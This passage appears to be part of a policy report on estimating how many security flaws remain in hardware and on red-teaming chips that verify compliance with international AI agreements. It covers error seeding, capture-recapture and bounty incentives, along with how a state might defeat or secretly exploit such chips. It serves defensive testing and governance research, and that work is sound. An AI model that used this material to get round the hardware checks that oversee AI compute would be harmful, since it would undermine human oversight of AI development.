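A contest that does find flaws can give an estimate of how many are left. In error seeding, the organisers plant *S* flaws and the teams find *s* of them, along with *n* real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the teams found the same share of both:

Estimated number of real flaws = *n* × *S* ÷ *s*

Figures from Hack@DAC and FETT can show how the formula works. In 2018, Hack@DAC teams found 9 of the 16 bugs that spanned several modules. FETT's researchers found 10 vulnerabilities. Together, these numbers give:

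10 × 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 18

On this estimate, about eight vulnerabilities in the FETT processors went unnoticed. This is only illustrative, because the two exercises had different participants, designs and methods. Five of the 16 bugs were already in the original design, and teams found four of the 11 that the organisers had planted. Using only the planted bugs would raise the estimated total from 18 vulnerabilities to about 28.

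A fairer calculation uses only the 2018 Hack@DAC final. According to the table of bugs in the study by Dessouky and colleagues, the teams found 10 of 21 planted bugs and 9 that were already in the design:

9 × 21 ÷ 10 ≈ 19

This suggests that the teams missed about ten of the original chip's security bugs. With so few planted bugs, chance alone could put the true total between about 13 and 35.

FETT's organisers could not have used error seeding to estimate how many flaws remained undiscovered, because the known vulnerabilities they left were in the demonstration software. They would have needed to plant secret flaws in the processors' protections.

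The method depends on planting realistic flaws, because the estimate will be too low if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. Comparing the altered design with the public original can make planted flaws too easy to find. Rostami and colleagues' language models found 83% of them this way, but 54% when other changes disguised them. A team that had found ten real flaws would estimate a total of 12 real flaws from the first figure and about 19 from the second.

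Researchers also use planted flaws to test their tools. *Encarsia* describes a way to insert bugs automatically into three open-source RISC-V processors, with a formal proof that each bug changes the processor's behaviour. The fuzzers tested in the paper could not reach large parts of the designs and often missed bugs or raised false alarms. If such a fuzzer finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that a design has no bugs.

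### Counting flaws from the overlap between teams

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. In a security test, two teams search the same design independently, and no flaws need to be planted.

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

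12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain undiscovered. If they had found only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 60. A small overlap suggests that both teams have found only a fraction of the flaws.

The organisers planted 21 bugs in 2018, so this method can be checked against a known total. The human teams found 10 and the formal tool found 9, with 3 in common. Capture-recapture therefore gives an estimate of 10 × 9 ÷ 3 = 30, which is 9 too many. One reason may be that people and formal tools are good at finding different kinds of bugs, so their results overlap less than those of two independent searches. Chance may also have played a part, since an overlap of 4 would have given an estimate of 22.5.

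Two teams of people are more likely to produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low, because both tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose a design has ten easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds ten flaws, about eight of which the other team also finds. The estimate is then about 12 instead of 20, because it leaves out most of the hard flaws, which neither team finds.

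Teams that share information or tools also find too many of the same bugs. Most Hack@DAC teams now use language models, and teams that use the same model may find and miss the same bugs. An organiser who wants a useful estimate should choose teams with different methods and keep them from sharing information.

Most bounties collect poor data for this purpose. Intel and AMD pay only the first person to report a flaw, so researchers have little reason to write up a flaw they suspect someone else has already reported. An organiser could fix this by paying something for duplicate reports and publishing how many people found each flaw.

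### What rare discoveries reveal

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) extends the comparison with ecology to fuzzing by treating each new kind of program behaviour as a new species. A fuzzer that has found nothing new for an hour may have nothing left to find, or it may be about to reach something rare. Böhme argues that almost all the information about undiscovered species is in the rare ones already seen.

The simplest estimate uses *f*₁, the number of species that the fuzzer has seen exactly once:

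Chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ *f*₁ ÷ number of inputs so far

If a fuzzer has run a million programs and seen 200 behaviours only once, the next program has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes how to use *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice, to estimate how many species are still missing. A standard formula from ecology puts the minimum at about:

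*f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

The same formula applies to a contest with many teams. If only one team found each of eight flaws, and exactly two teams found each of four others, there are probably at least about 64 ÷ 8 = 8 flaws that no team found.

Böhme's estimates concern the next input from the same fuzzer, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs the way a fuzzer does. After weeks of fuzzing, the estimated chance of further discoveries could be tiny even if the fuzzer had never produced the sequence of commands that exposes XiangShan's memory-mapping bug. An engineer who had read the specification could write that sequence in an afternoon.

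### How fast attackers might find the remaining flaws

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, gives a way to convert an estimate of the number of flaws into a worst-case failure rate. The method assumes that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

Suppose testers find a particular flaw at a rate of λ per hour. It survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λ*t*), so on average it adds λe^(−λ*t*) to the future rate of breaks. An easy flaw adds little because testers have almost certainly removed it. A very hard one adds little because attackers rarely find it. The worst case lies in between, when λ = 1/*t*, and is 1/(e*t*), where e ≈ 2.718. For a design that starts with *N* flaws:

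Rate of breaks after *t* hours ≤ *N* ÷ (e × *t*)

If a design started with 20 flaws and received 13,000 hours of testing, attackers would need at least 1,767 hours on average to find the next one. This minimum doesn't depend on how hard each flaw is to find. Bishop and Bloomfield checked it against test data from a set of programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum.

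If people start using a program in a new way, its previous hours of testing give no information about the faults they may now encounter. Similarly, 13,000 hours of attacks on a chip through software would give no information about its resistance to attacks with lasers.

The formula also explains why the last flaws take so long to remove. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. In another project, engineers increased total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Those figures describe ordinary use, and an attacker may go straight to a fault that normal users would almost never encounter.

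### Repairs and serious flaws

Repairs make old test results harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that testing can give confidence in the repair only if the program runs for a long time afterwards. During FETT, researchers retested four repaired vulnerabilities. A retest can confirm that the original attack no longer works, but the new code has not been through the 13,000 hours of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried about the long run, since later testing should also find most of the serious faults that repairs introduce. But if a manufacturer repairs a design just before production, there is little time for that testing.

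None of these estimates accounts for how much damage a flaw can do. A missed flaw in a display controller may be harmless, but one in the root of trust could let an attacker forge every report the chip signs. Suppose an estimate leaves four undiscovered flaws, and each has a 10% chance of exposing the signing key. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

In the 2018 contest, the five planted bugs that both the teams and the formal tool missed included an encryption key stored in unprotected memory. A detection rate of 84% does not show that a design is secure, because a single remaining bug in a critical part can compromise it. Organisers could plant several flaws in the root of trust and report the detection rate for that part separately.

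Littlewood and colleagues observe that after the first successful attack, many more may follow with little effort. The time until the first discovery then matters more than the average rate of discovery, because an attacker can use the same flaw on every chip of that design.

### What a successful attack proves

Drawing a conclusion from a successful attack doesn't require any of these statistical assumptions. The attacks on Sanctum prove that someone with the same access could read the contents of an enclave in that version of the design, however many other people tried and failed.

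A successful attack also puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking a chip. After IOActive imaged the RP2350's memory, for example, a buyer could use the price of machine time and skilled labour to estimate the cost of reading it. The minimum may be lower, since another attacker may know a cheaper method.

Designers can learn more from a successful attack than from a test that finds no flaws. DARPA reported that FETT's findings were guiding the next phase of SSITH. Rebello added that taking part had led several teams to document their protections rigorously and in terms outsiders could understand.

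The number of breaks is a poor way to rank designs. CHERI did worse than Morpheus II in FETT, but researchers attacked the two under different conditions and for an unknown number of hours. CHERI's public source code may have helped researchers find flaws that its designers could then correct. A design that few people understand may go longer without a known break even if it is less secure.

### Evidence from proofs and design reviews

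Testers cannot establish some properties by trying inputs one at a time. Suppose a circuit leaks its key for only one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a billion inputs a second, checking them all would take about 585 years. If the circuit is small enough, a formal tool can sometimes prove in one run that no input leaks the key.

Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses in such proofs. The proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the product rather than the product itself. Sanctum is an example of the second weakness, as Dessouky and colleagues noted in 2018 that the proofs about it covered an abstract model and did not ensure that the hardware was secure. Two years later, a researcher in FETT got into Sanctum's enclaves through the firmware.

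Design reviews can find problems that neither tests nor proofs would reveal, such as a specification that calls for a broken hash function. Reviewers can also favour simple designs and small changes to already trusted parts. A good record with earlier products helps, but less than one might expect. If all *n* designs produced by a method have succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one succeeds as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%, after five successes.

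Looking back in 2011 on their paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the same two researchers argued that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence that a system has no faults at all, but not direct evidence that it fails less often than, say, once in a million hours. They also complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false, which makes it hard to decide how much confidence a proof deserves.

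*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test a theory that derives a cautious prediction of future performance from this confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides the mathematics for combining such confidence with test results. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst result consistent with them.

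A simplified version shows how much the two kinds of evidence help each other. Suppose reviewers have some confidence that a chip has no flaw the attackers could find, but no idea how easy it would be to break if it does have one. The chip then survives a test. The table gives the worst-case chance that it also survives a second period of equally intense attack:

| Reviewers' confidence that there is no flaw to find | Worst case without the first test | Worst case after a clean first test |
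|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

The first row is harsher than Littlewood and Strigini's even odds because the method assumes the worst about anything the reviewers don't know. A clean test adds the most confidence when proofs and reviews have already provided some, but not near-certainty. The test must also cover the same attacks as the proofs and reviews. A proof about a chip's source code could raise the reviewers' confidence that software cannot extract the key, but their confidence that a laser cannot extract it would stay at 0%.

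## Testing AI verification chips that a rival state may want to defeat

A record of failed attacks predicts future ones only if the future attackers resemble the testers. A state that wants to cheat on an AI agreement has little in common with a bounty hunter:

| | Bounty hunter | State |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Own time and money, in the hope of a reward | Tens of millions of dollars for one project |
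| Time | Hours to months | Years, including after the chips are in use |
| Chips | A few, bought or rented | Thousands, some of which it can afford to destroy |
| Inside help | None | Bribed engineers, altered shipments, access to a factory |
| After finding a flaw | Reports it for money or reputation | May tell nobody |

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a 2025 call for research on AI verification chips, distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A minimal adversary, such as a typical company, doesn't look for ways to break the rules. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected, and an overt one cheats openly. Longview thinks the chips probably can't stop an overt adversary, but could deter a covert one by making tampering expensive or likely to leave traces.

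### Fifty specialists for three years

Suppose a state assigns 50 specialists to a verification chip for three years, and each works 2,000 hours a year:

- 50 × 3 × 2,000 = 300,000 hours
- 300,000 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 23 times the total for FETT

If each specialist costs $300,000 a year including equipment, the project costs $45 million, which is the price of 1,500 H100 chips.

A large state could easily find 50 people. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) counted 151 Chinese companies that supply software vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The companies employ at least 1,190 researchers, who provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. Few of these researchers may know how to attack hardware, but a programme of this kind can be that large.

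Testers would learn little about such a project from a clean test the size of FETT. By the 3/*h* rule, 13,000 clean hours could not rule out a rate of one break per 4,333 hours. At that rate, the state's team would break the chip about 69 times. To be 95% confident that the team had no more than a 10% chance of breaking the chip even once, testers would need about 8.5 million clean hours. No organiser could pay for that, so an exercise would be useful mainly for finding flaws while designers can still fix them.

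### Why a state might keep a flaw secret

Cary and Del Rosso compare software vulnerabilities to raspberries because a stockpile of them soon becomes useless as companies patch their products. But a flaw in a chip's permanent start-up code lasts as long as the chip, so a state could find one before an agreement takes effect and still use it years later.

The state can report the flaw and collect any reward, or keep it in order to cheat. A simple formula gives the expected value of keeping it:

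*s* × [(1 − *c*) × *V* − *c* × *L*]

Here *s* is the chance that the flaw still works when the state needs it, *V* is the gain from cheating undetected, *c* is the chance that other evidence exposes the cheating, and *L* is the loss if that happens. With invented figures of *V* = $10 billion, *L* = $5 billion, *s* = 50% and *c* = 20%:

0.5 × (0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $5 billion) = $3.5 billion

No realistic bounty could match that. But if whistleblowers, power meters and network taps raise *c* to two thirds, the value of keeping the flaw falls to zero, and at any higher *c* the state does better not to cheat. Spending on other layers of verification may therefore do more to make a flaw useless than spending the same amount on a prize.

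The state also has to consider what its rivals know. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will find the same flaw and use it to cause the state $10 billion of harm, reporting the flaw saves an expected $5 billion, which is more than the $3.5 billion from keeping the flaw secret. A state that wants the agreement mainly to restrain others would report the flaw without any reward. A reward of a few million dollars would change a government's decision only if reporting the flaw and keeping it secret were worth almost the same.

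Rewards work better on individuals. A few million dollars may persuade an academic or a security company to report a flaw they would otherwise sell or not look for. It may also persuade a member of the state's own team to reveal one. If each of the 50 specialists has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the flaw, there is a 14% chance that at least one does so within three years. If a reward and a safe way to leave the country raised each specialist's yearly chance to 1%, the three-year chance would be 78%. These figures assume that all 50 know about the flaw, and a careful agency would tell fewer people.

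Outsiders can also find a flaw that a state is keeping secret. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, the flaw has a 59% chance of staying secret for five years. At 40% a year, that chance falls to 8%. A standing reward that encourages outsiders to search can therefore affect a state that would never claim it, provided the inspectors can respond when someone else reports the flaw.

A state might also report the weaker flaws it finds and keep the best one secret. A long list of reports from a government laboratory would help the designers, but it would not show that the laboratory had reported everything.

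### Who learns of a flaw first in China and the United States

China's rules give its government early knowledge of many flaws. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. According to Cary and Del Rosso, companies must also report vulnerabilities in products they use. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

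The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, so a report meant for defence can reach people who carry out attacks. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and called the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

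The government appears to enforce the rules. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes how the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

In 2017 China stopped its security experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for finding flaws in common products. The head of the security company Qihoo 360 called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". An unknown flaw in a verification chip would have value to an intelligence agency, unlike the flaws that organisers planted in the competitions Chinese teams have since won.

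The United States has no general duty to report flaws, but its government also keeps some for its own use. Officials decide case by case, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a flaw the government has discovered. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the process led to 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten came from reconsidering earlier years' cases, which suggests the government had first decided to keep those flaws. The government does not know how many of the 39 have been patched.

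*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (Zetter Zero Day) notes that the government did not reveal how many flaws it kept secret, so the share it discloses is unknown. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because of the coming flood of flaws found with AI.

An AI agreement could require its members to report any flaw they find in a verification chip. Although inspectors can count chips, they cannot check whether a government laboratory knows of a flaw, so enforcement would depend on leaks, intelligence work and the risk of someone else finding the flaw.

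### Proposals to attack verification hardware

Researchers on AI verification have proposed testing the hardware by attacking it before states rely on it. Baker and colleagues suggest red teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. They suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA could fund the wider research. NIST does not appear to have run such a contest.

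*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes bug bounties that cover the factory's oversight procedures as well as the flexHEG design. Intelligence agencies would regularly try to compromise production and earn rewards if they succeeded. Independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. This too remains a proposal, since nobody yet manufactures flexHEG devices at scale.

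Longview's call offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for several kinds of work, including attacks on the security features of leading AI chips such as the H100. Longview was especially interested in flaws that a manufacturer cannot patch. Applicants could propose a dedicated team, a closed competition for vetted experts with plenty of time and resources, or an open competition. Longview also wanted the results to convince observers without technical training. The call closed in June 2025 and does not appear to have led to a public competition on an AI chip so far.

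Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which commissioned the flexHEG studies, has gone furthest in paying for regular attacks, though the targets are software. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) set aside £20 million for teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs and for one independent red team, which would receive £2–3 million to attack all the builders' work. Projects were due to start in September 2026. The software could include parts of the system that runs AI models, but the funding call excludes physical side channels and supply-chain attacks.

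ARIA's nearly £50 million *Scaling Trust* programme will include an arena where red teams earn rewards for showing weaknesses in how AI agents cooperate. ARIA planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but postponed the launch. The arena targets agents rather than verification chips, but the programme's research funding can cover tamper-resistant hardware, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1*.

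More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But no one appears to have held a public exercise on a chip made to verify compliance with an AI agreement. The contests for AI agents at two hardware conferences that year used other designs.

### Should the design be public?

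Aarne and Petrie argue that keeping the system's design secret would achieve little, because the most dangerous attackers are the states in the agreement, which would know how it works anyway. Publishing the design would mainly let independent experts check it.

They also want designers to justify each choice to partners who distrust them, because a hidden weakness can look like an ordinary design decision. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. If the designers can't explain why they made an odd choice over the alternatives, their partners can reject it.

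But not every attacker will be a member of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful AI model may require breaking only one device, and a criminal group or a non-member state would benefit from published plans. Even a member state would save time on reverse engineering. Language models strengthen this objection because they make published source code easy to search.

FETT doesn't settle the question, because Morpheus II differed from the open designs in more than how much its attackers knew.

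The case for openness seems stronger for source code and firmware than for the enclosure, as long as the designers publish the code well before manufacture and treat the first wave of discoveries as part of the design work. A drawing of the enclosure's sensors could show an attacker where to drill, and reviewers can't prove a physical barrier correct as they sometimes can a circuit. As a compromise, the designers could give the enclosure's plans to every member state and its chosen testers but not to the public, though they would lose the help of outsiders like the one who broke into Sanctum.

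Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement in which two blocs of countries design and build the enclosures for each other's chips. Each bloc then has a reason to look for flaws in the enclosures it builds and make them as strong as possible, because a weakness would help its rival cheat. The blocs would handle the guarantee processor differently, since its designers could hide a way to restrict the rival's chips. Each device could contain one processor from each bloc and lock itself if their outputs differ. The overhead might then rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

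### A model exercise

An exercise for a verification chip could combine the best features of earlier ones and correct some of their weaknesses:

| Feature | Weakness it repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The real chip, firmware and enclosure | FETT tested emulated processors with no physical package | About $30,000 per AI chip; flaws in the circuits emerge when they are expensive to fix |
| Physical attack in scope | Remote bounties cannot test lasers, voltage faults or probes | Laboratory equipment and destroyed chips |
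| Secretly planted flaws | A clean result may mean that nobody looked in the right place | Altered devices, with a risk that one reaches a customer |
| Published hours per target | DARPA gave only a total for all the FETT processors | Detailed records, which also show attackers what testers neglected |
| Large standing rewards | Small prizes with deadlines encourage shallow searches | Millions of dollars in reserve, and staff to check reports |
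| A new round after each revision | Repairs can fail or create new flaws | Months of delay |
| AI agents among the attackers | FETT took place before language models could find such flaws | Computing, false alarms and possible leaks to the model's provider |

The first round should test source code and an emulated version of the security block before manufacture. The second would test chips from a pilot batch, in their enclosures.

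**Planted flaws.** The organisers could publish a hash of the list of planted flaws before the exercise. When they release the list afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they didn't change it. They could plant some flaws without adding new circuits, by disconnecting a tamper sensor or making a glitch detector less sensitive in some of the devices. If they planted flaws in the source code, they would have to withhold the clean version until the round ended, so that contestants couldn't find the flaws by comparing the two versions.

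Measuring a team's detection rate precisely takes many planted flaws. If a team finds 15 of 20, its rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. The organisers should also report separate rates for different kinds of attack, which requires still more flaws.

Planted flaws make it slightly riskier for a state's team to hide what it finds. Suppose the team has found 20 planted flaws and 5 real ones, and can't tell them apart. If it hides one at random, there is an 80% chance that the flaw is planted and therefore useless for cheating. But the organisers would see only one missed flaw, which looks like an honest failure. To prevent teams from adjusting their reports based on what others have found, all teams could submit encrypted findings by the same deadline, then release the decryption keys together.

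**Attacks on production.** The rules could also let some teams act as insiders. MITRE's *Attack Phase Flags and Scenarios*, which sets out the rules for a contest, has attackers play a technician whom a rival has paid to harm a fictional chip company. They have unrestricted physical access to an engineer's security device but do not know its PIN. Teams attacking a real factory would need much stricter supervision.

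Such attacks would test the sampling that Aarne and Petrie propose, in which inspectors examine one device in every thousand. If an attacker slips in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the inspectors pick at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

It is only 1% for ten altered devices. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against secretly training a large model on altered chips, but a poor one against stealing a model with a single device. Inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration.

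**Rewards.** The top reward should pay for deep study even when success is unlikely. If an attack on the root of trust takes 2,000 hours at $100 an hour and has a 5% chance of success, the researcher breaks even at:

(2,000 × $100) ÷ 0.05 = $4 million

That is twice Apple's maximum. Smaller payments could go to duplicates and incomplete attacks. In its second challenge, Raspberry Pi asked people to get in touch if they had found a leak but could not yet exploit it, because the company cared more about protecting its code than seeing a complete attack.

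A large reward could tempt an engineer to plant a flaw and have a friend claim the money, so the organisers would need to investigate how each flaw got into the design. The law may also keep some researchers from taking part. Cary and Del Rosso cite evidence that certain foreign firms reported far fewer vulnerabilities after the United States added them to a trade restriction list. An international exercise would need permission to pay researchers in every member state, and an exemption from rules that require them to report their findings to one government first.

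**Repeat rounds and AI agents.** ARIA's software programme runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one week of attack and one week of review. The red team can watch the builders throughout, so it does not have to spend its attack week learning the system. That schedule would suit firmware, but new circuits take much longer. Raspberry Pi needed almost a year to release its corrected RP2350.

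ARIA requires its red team to use AI, and expects each building team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. These figures mostly describe software, but firmware is software too. Organisers could run the AI models on isolated machines to prevent AI companies and their governments from seeing the flaws first.

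A rough budget for one year might be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five independent teams of ten people, at $300,000 each | $15 million |
| 200 AI chips at $30,000 | $6 million |
| Computing for AI agents | $5 million |
| Reserve for rewards | $20 million |
| Total | $46 million |

The teams would work 100,000 hours a year, nearly eight times FETT's total, and would match the state's project in three years. The budget leaves out the pilot batch and the altered devices. Even if these doubled the budget, the exercise would cost less than 0.1% of the $120 billion needed to replace 4 million H100s.

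### When someone finds a flaw after deployment

The cheapest response to a flaw is a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could block their chips unless the owner installs updates regularly, for example every three months. The parties could shorten the interval in an emergency. Regular updates would prevent an owner from running the flawed version for long. However, an update does not help if the flaw is in the permanent start-up code, because the attacker takes control before the new firmware runs.

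If a flaw lets owners extract signing keys, inspectors have to stop trusting reports from every affected chip. They also have to reconsider old reports, since they may not know when an owner first found the flaw. They could check those reports against records from power meters and network taps to see which are still believable.

There are more ways to respond to a flaw that requires physical access. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips, random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras and a log of when each device was on or off. An owner who switched off a chip to attack it with a laser would have to explain the gap in the log. These measures could temporarily compensate for a weak enclosure, but inspectors would need more access to data centres than the chips were supposed to require.

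Replacing a part is faster than replacing the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider moving the guarantee processor to the network card or to the controller that manages the hardware, since technicians can replace either one. If a new card cost $1,000, fitting 4 million would cost $4 billion. But retrofitted parts are easier to separate from the AI chip, so they may also need a new enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading AI chip designs to fix a flaw would take one to four years, and that the old chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. During that time the parties could limit how many affected chips an owner may connect, or let the chips run only with a licence that expires. Licences would work only if the flaw didn't also let the owner forge them.

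Licences would also let whoever issues them shut down a country's AI industry, so states would probably insist that several parties approve any restriction. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use the fuses in the enclosure as a remote off switch.

The parties would need to agree on these responses before anyone finds a flaw, because the response affects whether a state reports it. If a report immediately shut down the reporting state's own chips, even an honest government would have a reason to stay silent. A fixed period for repairs, with extra inspections for every member in the meantime, would give states less reason to hide a flaw.
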